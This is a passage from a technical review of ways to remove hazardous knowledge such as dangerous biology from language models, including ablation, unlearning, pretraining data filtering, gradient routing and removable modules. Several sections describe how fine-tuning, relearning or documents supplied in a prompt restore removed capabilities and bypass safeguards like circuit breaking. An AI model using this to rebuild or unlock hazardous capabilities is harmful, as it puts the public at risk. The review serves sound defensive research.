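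*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) trained transformers to memorise wrong labels in 12 text classification tasks and found that how they memorised them depended on the task. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) used two benchmarks to compare methods for locating memorised text. In the first, they inserted a sequence into known weights and checked whether each method could find those weights. In the second, they deleted the neurons that each method picked and measured how much the model forgot. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could find neurons that contributed to memorising a sequence, but deleting these neurons often affected other memorised sequences.

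Most of this research concerns neurons, but recalling a passage word for word also requires the model's attention mechanism. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) studied the attention weights of three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. Its evidence about where recall happens is indirect because it comes from separate classifiers trained on those weights. Still, a developer who searches only the MLP neurons may miss part of what produces the recall.

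### Compensation after ablation

Many of these experiments delete a component and measure how much worse the network becomes. This is an imperfect measure of the component's role because the other components can change what they do in response. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a language model and found that another layer could compensate for the missing one without retraining. The later layer received a different input and so produced a different output. They also found that late MLP layers normally act as a counterweight by lowering the score of the model's most likely next token.

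Suppose component A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, a backup component adds nothing, and a late MLP subtracts 1, for a total of 2. After A is ablated, the backup adds 1.5 and the MLP subtracts only 0.5, so the total falls to 1. An evaluator who judged A by this drop of 1 would underestimate its contribution of 3. The evaluator might also overlook the backup, because ablating it alone would have no effect.

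A large fall can be just as misleading. If the backup adds only 0.4 to the right answer's score and a wrong answer scores 0.5, the model gets the question wrong every time. On a test that records only right and wrong answers, the capability would seem to be gone, even though the backup still raises the right answer's score and a slightly different prompt might bring the capability out. Some of the fall may also come from general disruption. A single ablation can therefore understate a component's importance or overstate how completely the capability has been removed.

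McGrath and colleagues saw compensation in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. Lepori and colleagues had avoided dropout because it might encourage backups, but McGrath and colleagues' result shows that avoiding it does not rule them out. Ablating components in combination would reveal more backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and a network with 100 components already has 4,950 pairs. McGrath and colleagues also found that ablating one layer usually affects only a few later ones, which should make the search easier.

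### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Causal tracing is a common way to find where a network stores an individual fact. An experimenter disturbs the input so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original internal state at one point in the network. If the right answer returns, that point seems to matter for the fact. This makes it a natural place to edit the fact, and researchers often took successful edits as confirmation that they had found where it was stored.

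Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show that the place where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict where editing works best, and that edits elsewhere can work better. They point out that a successful edit at the expected site doesn't show that the site was necessary or the best choice, or that edits succeed more often where the tracing signal is stronger. One likely reason is that a fact passes through many layers on its way to the output, so restoring it at one layer brings back the answer, but an edit at another can overwrite it. Some newer studies check localisation against editing results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, compares three localisation methods with the results of direct edits at different layers.

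*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) argues that localisation can still help with removal, depending on what one localises. Earlier research distinguished two stages in how models recall facts about athletes. Certain MLP layers look up the athlete and add information about their sport to the model's internal state, and later components extract that information and turn it into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing, which measure effects on the output, tend to pick out the extraction stage. Editing that stage may change the answer but leave the fact in the model.

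Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only selected components in each run. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read the correct sport from the model's internal state and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They matched the number of trainable parameters between the lookup edits and those guided by causal tracing, so that edit size would not skew the comparison.

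When the questions were changed to multiple choice, only the lookup edits carried over to a meaningful degree, and the models chose the new answer over 40% more often than with the other localisation methods. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Probes could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy after the causal tracing edits, but were much less accurate after the lookup edits.

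This supports choosing components by mechanism, but the relearning result comes from one kind of task, and even there a fifth of the information came back. When Guo and colleagues edited every athlete in a sport, relearning was too easy under all the methods, because a model that relearns that half of the group plays basketball can guess the rest. On CounterFact, a more varied set of facts, none of the edited models relearned much, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

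Guo and colleagues also did not find a part that a developer could delete. Many facts pass through the lookup layers, so deleting those layers would probably have removed the model's knowledge of the other athletes' sports too. The researchers instead edited the weights in those layers, using an extra loss to protect the facts they wanted to keep.

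## What models know when the target data were never in training

Models trained on filtered text are the reference for judging removal, so it matters how much of the target knowledge they still have. Researchers have filtered training text in two ways. Document-level filtering drops every text that a word list or a classifier flags. Token-level filtering keeps the text but stops the model from learning the flagged words.

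### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. The final stage, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, included more scientific papers and instructions. To build their filters, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology and kept 6,178 of the terms. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the final stage. Their weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed only about half of them.

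WMDP questions can often be answered without knowing the subject, and always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part. O'Brien and colleagues therefore gave three larger language models only the answer options and set aside the 405 questions that all three got right. They also ran a completion test, in which the prompt omits the options and the model's answer is whichever of the four it assigns the highest probability.

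| Biology questions from WMDP | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All multiple-choice questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| Completion test | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |

On the 868 harder questions, the filtered models beat chance by about half as much as the unfiltered model did. On the completion test, the strongly filtered model did no better than chance. That test is less sensitive, however, since even the unfiltered model beat chance by only 11 points.

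Researchers at Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to score each document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. At the threshold they chose, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the margin above chance (25%) fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They describe the model only as medium-sized, and its low score without filtering suggests that it had little hazardous knowledge to lose.

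### Filtering single tokens

Target knowledge also appears in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early model trained on English documents, learned some French from phrases quoted in them. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep such passages or discard the entire document.

Rathi and Radford tried to keep a model from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous capability, while preserving its knowledge of biology. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into features that people can describe in words, to label medical tokens in a sample of texts. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to flag medical tokens in the whole training set. In one version, loss masking, the model still received the flagged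 tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In the other, removal, they also replaced each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering did less damage to performance on biology than document filtering for the same rise in loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, models filtered by either method scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside medicine and biology. When asked common health questions, the token-filtered models used medical words but almost always wrongly, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text nearly as well as an unfiltered model, but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease.

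The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. Rathi and Radford measure it as a slowdown, the compute spent on the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. This measure is roughly the inverse of a compute ratio, but it compares models of different sizes rather than stages of one training run. The models span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so the 7,000 figure probably relies on extending the curve below the smallest model. Rathi and Radford also removed non-medical tokens from the test texts, so ordinary English prose does little to narrow the gap.

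A growing slowdown does not mean that larger filtered models know less medicine. Suppose that the loss on medical text is A · C^(−α) without filtering and B · C^(−β) with it, where C is the training compute. Finding the compute at which the unfiltered model matches the filtered one gives

slowdown = (B/A)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α)

If β is half of α, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the slowdown tenfold, but the filtered model's loss still falls. Rathi and Radford report this pattern, with a smaller exponent for the filtered models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues likewise found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as they grew to 5 billion parameters. A developer who needs the capability to stay below a fixed level also has to know how fast the filtered models improve.

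### Where the remaining knowledge comes from

A model trained on filtered data can score above chance on a test of the target knowledge because the filter missed some target text, because the model inferred that knowledge from general data, or because general data taught it skills that help with any test, such as ruling out implausible answers.

Even a good filter can miss a lot of text. O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught 98% of the target documents in a labelled test set. If 1% of their roughly 410 million main-stage documents were target data, a filter that caught 98% of them would still miss about 80,000. Such documents may not matter much. The weaker of their two filters let back in nearly half of the flagged documents in the final stage, and these seem to have added little, since the two models' scores on the 868 harder questions differ by less than a point. This is only a partial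 check, because both filters start from the same word list and neither would catch hazardous information written in plain language.

Labelled test sets can also mislead. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the classifiers Chen and colleagues tried at recognising harmful documents that a language model had written for the test. When they added it to their filter as a second step, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

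Rathi and Radford tested the effect of labelling errors by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. When the labels were fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. The difference between their slowdowns of 30 and 7,000 also suggests that document-filtered models got much of their medical knowledge from passages in documents the filter kept.

O'Brien and colleagues did the most to separate knowledge from test-taking skill. Judging by their figures, the three larger models got between 27% and 34% of the 868 harder questions right when they saw only the answer options. The filtered models' scores of 34% and 35% are hardly better, although the larger models may have needed some biology to guess so well. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of false biology to the final stage of training, and the filtered models'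 scores on hazardous questions often rose. They suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at using clues in the questions.

Differences in test-taking skill do not explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. Fine-tuning on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents raised both models' scores by about 2 points and left the gap almost unchanged.

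None of the three studies isolates inferable knowledge. That would require knowing every place a fact appears in the training text, because otherwise a correct answer might come from a passage the filter missed. Ghosal and colleagues came closer in their Wikipedia experiments, which used facts they could find in only one article. Chen and colleagues used ordinary WMDP questions, so the remaining 5.8 points could come from missed documents, inference or clues in the answer options.

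If an ablated model and a filtered one both score 34% on multiple-choice questions, test-taking skill may account for much of the agreement. Comparing them on a completion test or free-form answers would be more informative.

### Learning the missing material later

If a filtered model lacks the knowledge, an attacker has to teach it, whereas a little training may be enough to bring back knowledge that a safeguard only suppresses. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, which trains small adapters to scramble the internal states that harmful text produces. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which has little to do with hazardous biology, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning better than those with circuit breaking alone when trained for 10,000 steps on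 305 million tokens from papers on hazardous biology.

They acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, so the harder part may be getting good training data. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Rathi and Radford found a much smaller advantage for document filtering. They measured how many tokens of medical text a model needed in fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model's loss. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training that pushes the model's internal states on target text toward a random direction. At 1.8 billion parameters, document-filtered models needed about 1.5 times as many tokens as models treated with RMU, while models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. The two studies differ in subject, safeguard and measure, so their results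 do not necessarily conflict. For every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute.

Filtering may also work better for facts than for behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's 1.7-billion-parameter models, which had been trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. These models were only slightly harder than unfiltered ones to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and they were easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity does not depend on precise knowledge. A model trained without the obvious examples of a behaviour may therefore be a poor example of a model that lacks the behaviour.

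### What filtering costs

The most compute-intensive version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter added only 0.83% to the compute for training one model. The training took about five days on 128 high-end processors, for a model far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Fortune (2025) reports that Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the study, said such work is rare in public research because of the cost and time involved. Companies could afford it but reveal little about their pretraining, she said, although OpenAI has stated that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight model.

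The larger burden is that each version needs its own training run. To compare filtering with removable modules, Roland and colleagues had to train five filtered models, one for each combination of permitted domains.

A developer can save some of this by training one filtered model and then training a copy further on the text the filter removed. Rathi and Radford think this would be reasonably efficient, because most of the effect of filtering appears early in training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving the weights unchanged and giving trusted users' models access to a database of the missing material.

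A broad filter also removes useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 8.4% of the main-stage documents. A much more lenient setting, which removed a flagged document only if the classifier rated it at least 50% likely to be target data, removed 0.94%, so many of the documents that the strong filter removed were probably harmless. The loss was still small on the tests they used. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the strong filter and to 44.8% with the weak one. The weak filter replaced the documents it removed with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of scientific text similar.

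Filtering training data is most likely to damage the knowledge closest to the target. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford saw slightly lower biology scores after token filtering, and more aggressive filters made their models worse in every area.

### Rebuilding the missing knowledge

Filtering the training data keeps facts out of a model's weights, but a capable model might rebuild them by reasoning from what it knows or by reading documents in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested only the second possibility. They had a language model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of papers on hazardous biology, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered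 model prevented this, but no defence worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

The abstract contained the answer, so the test shows that the models could find a fact in a text, but not that they could derive one. None of the three studies tested whether a filtered model could work out a missing body of knowledge by extended reasoning. Their models would also be poor subjects for such a test, since even those of O'Brien and colleagues were weaker than other open models of similar size.

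Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might acquire a dangerous capability from the few samples that a filter misses, or from a few examples that a search tool supplies. Filtering would then become less effective again beyond some size, and researchers could not predict this from the trend in the smaller models that Rathi and Radford studied.

A commenter raised the same objection in the forum discussion of GRAM, the removable-module method of Roland and colleagues, asking whether the method would still be useful once models can keep learning and derive whatever is missing. Roland and colleagues replied that the question applies equally to data filtering, which GRAM approximates, and that both would remain useful. If someone feeds a closed model enough virology for it to work out how to build a biological weapon, the developer can monitor that material and intervene before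 the model gives dangerous instructions. Rebuilding the knowledge also takes more compute than recalling it, since the model may have to read millions of tokens first.

The argument that missing knowledge is hard to supply in a prompt is convincing for broad expertise but weak for a single fact, which one abstract can supply. Relying on monitoring gives up some of the appeal of removal, because safety again depends on noticing misuse. But removal makes misuse easier to notice, since a prompt full of virology papers looks suspicious in a way that a one-line question may not. Rathi and Radford also point out that a model reasoning through an unfamiliar subject leaves much more text to inspect. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool probably gives an attacker limited help, because the attacker could use the same tool directly. That seems less true if combining the results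 is the hard part.

Monitoring doesn't help once the weights are public, because the developer no longer sees the prompts. In a later forum post, O'Brien writes that filtering alone cannot make open-weight models safe, and that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models become more capable. Deleting a module before release has the same limitation, because the base model can still read and reason about whatever a user gives it.

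## Confining knowledge by masking gradients during pretraining

A model trained on filtered data learns from every target document that the filter misses, and each version of the model needs its own training run. *Gradient routing* keeps the target data in the training set but restricts which weights can learn from them, so a developer can delete those weights after training.

### How gradient routing works

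*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Each training step has a forward pass, which produces the predictions and the loss, and a backward pass, which works back through the layers, using each layer's gradients to calculate those of the layer before. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it multiplies the gradients at chosen points by a mask weight that depends on the text. A mask weight of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, 0 blocks it, and a negative value reverses it, so the affected model weights move in the direction that raises the loss.

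Cloud and colleagues remove a capability from a language model with a procedure they call expand, route, ablate. They add new neurons to some of the MLP blocks and train the whole network from scratch on all the data. On target tokens, gradient masks weaken, block or reverse the updates to the original neurons in those blocks, so most of the learning happens in the new neurons. General tokens update the whole network, including the new neurons. After training, they delete the new neurons and briefly train the remaining network on general data.

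This recovery training is necessary because the new neurons are active on all text, so the rest of the network learns to depend on them and performs worse without them, even on general text. Deleting the same extra neurons from a control model trained without routing had almost no effect, so the damage comes from the routing and not from deletion alone.

An experiment with images shows that some capabilities are hard to separate. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them, routing the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 with an average error of 0.08, but its error on 0 to 4 was 0.32, and it drew nearly the same blur for all of them. The split required a strong penalty on the size of the 32 numbers. When a network was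 trained only on 5 to 9, without the penalty or any routing, a decoder could reconstruct 0 to 4 from the numbers it produced, also with an error of 0.08. Digits share so many strokes that a network trained on half of them can encode the rest almost as well.

### The first language-model experiments

In their main test, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on 400,000 simple children's stories. The target data were the stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, about 20% of the total. The researchers added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and set the mask for each token according to how much more often it appears in the target stories than in the others. "Tree" got the strongest mask, "bird" a weaker one and "the" none. Recovery training used 64 general stories and usually took no more than two steps.

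The researchers then hid some of the labels and treated the unlabelled target stories as general data. With incomplete labels, gradient routing raised the loss on target stories more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 target stories. With complete labels, the filtered model was the most resistant to retraining. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU once the researchers corrected for its general damage to the model.

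That damage was considerable and grew with the amount of data routed. In a sample from a version trained on more stories, the ablated model began an ordinary tale about a girl named Lily and wrote that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". The missing word is presumably "tree", which the model had lost even though it could still write a scene that called for it.

The negative masks may explain some of this. The strongest, −0.75, trains the original neurons to make "tree" less likely while the new neurons learn to make it more likely. Deleting the new neurons then leaves a network that has learned to avoid the word, which is closer to suppressing knowledge than to lacking it. Cloud and colleagues considered this possibility, but their preliminary measurements were evidence against it. Compared with a filtered model, the ablated models were better at predicting the routed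 words and worse at predicting the other words in target stories.

They also tried the method on virology, in a model with 0.7 billion parameters trained on about 13 billion tokens. They routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology texts (by 1.69). The researchers then trained the model for 32 steps on general text, followed by 20 steps on two virology documents to see how easily the subject came back. The loss ended 0.18 above its original value on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the virology figure, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in virology texts.

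Unequal retraining may explain part of the gap, since the model saw about 4,100 passages of general text but only two virology documents. Cloud and colleagues also don't report results for a model of this size trained on filtered data. The experiment therefore shows that the deletion affected virology more than other subjects, but not how closely the resulting model resembles one that never learned virology.

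### Absorption

Gradient routing can outperform filtering when many labels are missing, which is surprising because the unlabelled target stories could update the whole network. Cloud and colleagues explain this by *absorption*. Training on the labelled stories gives the new neurons features that are useful for all stories about trees. When an unlabelled tree story comes up, these neurons are active and already predict much of it, so little error remains for the original neurons to learn from. In the toy model above, with a fifth of the target data unlabelled (p = 0.2), the base ends up with a sixth of the capability.

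Absorption requires the module to be on when the network processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues tested an alternative called DEMix, which has one MLP for general stories and another for the target stories, which were about trees. Only one MLP runs on any given text. The unlabelled tree stories went to the general MLP, which could not use what the target MLP had learned and so learned about trees itself. Unless all the tree stories had labels, removing the target MLP improved predictions on them, because the general MLP had trained on far more text.

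The researchers also routed the single token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream in a model with 303 million parameters. After training, the output tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which they had not routed. They take this as a sign that related concepts gathered in the same place. But it is weak evidence for absorption, because language models tend to represent state names similarly anyway, so aligning one with a dimension may also align the others.

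Roland and colleagues also credit absorption for their method's advantage when half the labels were missing, but only as a hypothesis.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version of gradient routing that does less damage to the rest of the model. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer as the module. In their first experiment, this was 1 of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons per layer. What happens in a training step depends on the label of the text:

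| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Whole network runs | Module only |
| Labelled as general | Module set to zero | Base model only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network runs | Module and base model |

After training, the developer sets the module's weights to zero.

The 2024 version masks the gradients of the neurons' outputs, which also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers because the backward pass runs through those outputs. SGTM calculates all the gradients as usual and discards those for the base weights just before the update, so the module's gradients stay correct. The earlier version also let target data update some weights that remained after ablation, including all the layers without masks and the matrices that carry a block's results back to the residual stream, so target knowledge could enter them. By default, SGTM prevents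 target data from updating the base weights in both places.

The other major change is that the module is off during training on text labelled as general, so the base learns to work without it and SGTM does not need the earlier method's recovery training. For most of their results, Shilov and colleagues still make a small adjustment after ablation, training one bias for each token in the vocabulary on both target and general text. This prevents a model from getting a very high loss on target text merely because it gives certain words an extremely low probability.

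The text labelled as general must not contain target documents. The module is off when the network trains on this text, so absorption cannot occur and the base would learn any target material directly. Developers can reduce this risk by labelling as general only documents they are confident contain no target material and leaving doubtful ones unlabelled.

### Measuring leakage with two languages

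Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters. They trained it on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and in Spanish translation. They labelled a quarter of the English stories as general, left the rest unlabelled, and varied how many of the Spanish stories they labelled.

When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the ablated model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had never seen any. A model trained with a filter that missed the same 1% knew noticeably more Spanish. But SGTM learned English less efficiently. Its final English loss was about the same as the filtered model's loss after 80% of training.

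To express leakage as a number, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English text and increasing amounts of Spanish. They could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach a given loss:

leakage rate = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to match the ablated model's loss) ÷ (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data)

With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which gives a leakage rate of about 0.7%. The rate stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Filtering has a rate of 100% by definition, since the model learns from every target document the filter misses.

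Leakage rates were lower in larger models, at every level of missing labels. Shilov and colleagues see this as encouraging, but their models ranged only from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The larger models also trained on more text, so the trend could come from longer training as well as from size. Total leakage also may not fall when the rate does. If a large training set contained a billion unlabelled target tokens, a rate of 1% would still be equivalent to training the base on 10 million of them. Shilov and colleagues also cite research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew.

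They also varied both kinds of labelling error. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier found every Spanish story, and its advantage was particularly large when the classifier found 40% to 80% of them. For most combinations of errors, SGTM was worse than filtering at English. The text labelled as general contained no Spanish in any of these tests, so they don't show what would happen if it did.

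The errors were also random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as hazardous documents in plain language. A module trained on technical papers may be less able to absorb those documents. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) also distinguishes random from systematic errors, and uses monitors with systematic blind spots to test a form of gradient routing that places adapters on a frozen model.

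### A closer look at absorption

The low leakage rates are consistent with absorption, but they don't show how it happens. Shilov and colleagues therefore examined the gradients of a model trained with complete labels. They gave it new stories in both languages, without masking, and measured how strongly each story would change the module and the base, relative to the size of their weights. Spanish stories would mainly change the module, and English stories would mainly change the base.

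This supports the idea that target text comes to update the module by itself. But the base's weights received updates of similar size from both languages, only slightly larger for English. If the module had absorbed nearly everything, Spanish stories should have changed the base much less. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, because a large update doesn't necessarily teach the base any Spanish.

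The measure is also weak because the base contains about 30 times as many neurons as the module, so a change that is small relative to the base's weights may still be large in total. In addition, the model had learned from complete labels, whereas absorption is supposed to work during training with incomplete ones. A more direct test would train the same network twice on partly labelled data, with the module on for unlabelled text in one run and off in the other, and compare the leakage. The DEMix experiment comes close to this, but DEMix also differs from gradient routing in its architecture.

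### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Spanish and English are easier to separate than two sciences because their vocabularies are largely different. In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia (3.7 billion tokens). They used Wikipedia's topic classifier to find articles on biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They added no artificial labeling errors, but articles on other subjects also contain biology.

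They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, the researchers trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve for each group of subjects:

L = α · C^(−β)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute used for training, and α and β are constants. The curve gives the compute an ordinary model would need to reach any particular loss, from which they calculate a *compute penalty*:

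compute penalty = 1 − (compute an ordinary model needs to match the tested model's loss) ÷ (compute of the full-size ordinary model)

A 95% penalty on biology means that the model predicts biology articles only as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% of the compute. The penalty is close to 1 minus the compute ratio, but like Rathi and Radford's slowdown, it compares models of different sizes. A high penalty on biology means the removal was thorough, but the penalty on every other subject should be low.

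| Compute penalty by subject | SGTM after ablation | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The negative numbers arise because the filtered models had the same compute budget and spent the part saved on biology on other articles.

SGTM had a higher penalty on biology than either filter, possibly because the filtered models could still learn biology from the remaining articles, while SGTM may have absorbed some of that material into the module. Damage to the base may also explain some of the difference. SGTM's 38% penalty on neighbouring subjects is much larger than the weak filter's 7%, although both methods treated the same articles as biology. Shilov and colleagues count it in SGTM's favour that this penalty is below the strict filter's 67%, but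 a developer who wanted to keep medicine would probably prefer the weak filter. SGTM's 99% penalty on biology is also slightly uncertain, because the curve has to be extended below the smallest ordinary model, which used about 1.8% of the largest one's compute.

The higher loss on biology was spread over many tokens, so it did not come from a few words that the model had learned to avoid. Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with military history and warfare as the target.

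They also measured how quickly the models could relearn biology by training them on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until they matched the ordinary model's loss on biology. After treatment with RMU, the ordinary model needed only 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and both the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model needed 92 million, about two thirds of all the biology text in the training set. Compared with filtering, RMU did much worse here than in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

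A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their loss on general subjects was about the same as the SGTM model's. The SGTM model's loss on biology fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, and then the two followed the same trajectory. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially but most of it more deeply.

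These results all concern loss, because Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small to get meaningful results on the WMDP benchmark. Biology was probably also far more common in their training data than hazardous knowledge is in a real training set, so the module had more labelled text to learn from.

### Isolation against capability

A removable module is most useful if the model is good at the target subject while the module is on, because otherwise a developer has nothing to offer vetted users. The version of SGTM with the cleanest removal did badly on biology even before ablation. Its compute penalty was 85%, meaning it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. This is probably because biology articles could train only one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer, so the rest of the network could not adapt to them.

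Shilov and colleagues therefore tried looser masking. In the loosest version, the module had 256 neurons per layer. Training on biology articles could also update two sets of weights that remain after ablation: the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input) and the matrices that carry the MLPs' results back to the residual stream. The penalty on biology before ablation fell to 30%, and the model was almost as good as an ordinary one on other subjects.

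The tradeoff was weaker removal. After ablation, the base predicted biology as well as an ordinary model trained with 12% of the compute, a penalty of 88%. The filtered model matched one trained with about 5%, a penalty of about 95%. Training on the target data had stored some of its content in the shared weights, where it remained after the module was deleted.

Shilov and colleagues describe these as early findings. The versions also differed in module size and in how the researchers chose the text labelled as general, so looser masking may not explain the whole change. But other variants point in the same direction. When the researchers let biology articles update all the attention weights and the MLPs' output matrices, much as in Ghosal and colleagues' memorization sinks, the ablated model did better on other subjects, but for a given loss on those subjects it retained more biology knowledge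 than models trained with SGTM or either filter.

Strict masking makes sense for a developer who wants to publish a model without the target capability, because it doesn't matter then that the full model is weak. A developer who wants to give vetted users a capable model needs looser masking, but even the loosest version here performed on the target subject like a model trained with nearly a third less compute.

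### Routing without human labels

All these experiments require someone to decide in advance what counts as target data. *Learn to be Unlearned* (ICLR 2026) avoids this with clustered gradient routing, which automatically groups training texts with similar meanings. The method divides the model's weights into blocks and trains a small router to choose which block receives most of the update from each group. The forward pass still uses the whole network, as in the original method.

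To remove a particular text later, a developer uses the router to find which block to change, then applies an existing unlearning method to that block alone. On two unlearning benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, this damaged the rest of the model less than existing methods did, with comparable forgetting and remaining privacy risk. The method doesn't delete the block, which would contain other texts from the same groups. Because the groups come from the data, there may be no group that matches a capability the developer later wants to remove.

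## One removable module for each domain or source

SGTM reserves one part of a network for one target. A developer who wants to give some users virology capabilities and others cybersecurity capabilities needs a separate part for each. Two methods from 2026 extend the idea to multiple targets. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) gives each of a few broad domains its own module, and NULLs (natively unlearnable large language models) gives each of millions of documents its own combination of neurons.

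### How GRAM trains its modules

Roland and colleagues start with an ordinary transformer and add several small MLPs to the MLP block of every layer, one for each target domain. The large MLP, which they call the core, always runs. With four domains, the block computes

output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + m₃ · module₃(x) + m₄ · module₄(x)

where x is the block's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, the network has no router that learns where to send each token. During training, the label on the text determines which modules run, and after training the developer decides. The base model consists of the core MLPs and everything else outside the modules, including the attention weights and the embeddings.

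Two probabilities control the training. Auxiliary spread, p_as, is the chance that a batch of target text also updates the base. Core robustness, p_cr, is the chance that a randomly chosen module is on during a batch of general text.

| Batch | How often | Parts that run | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
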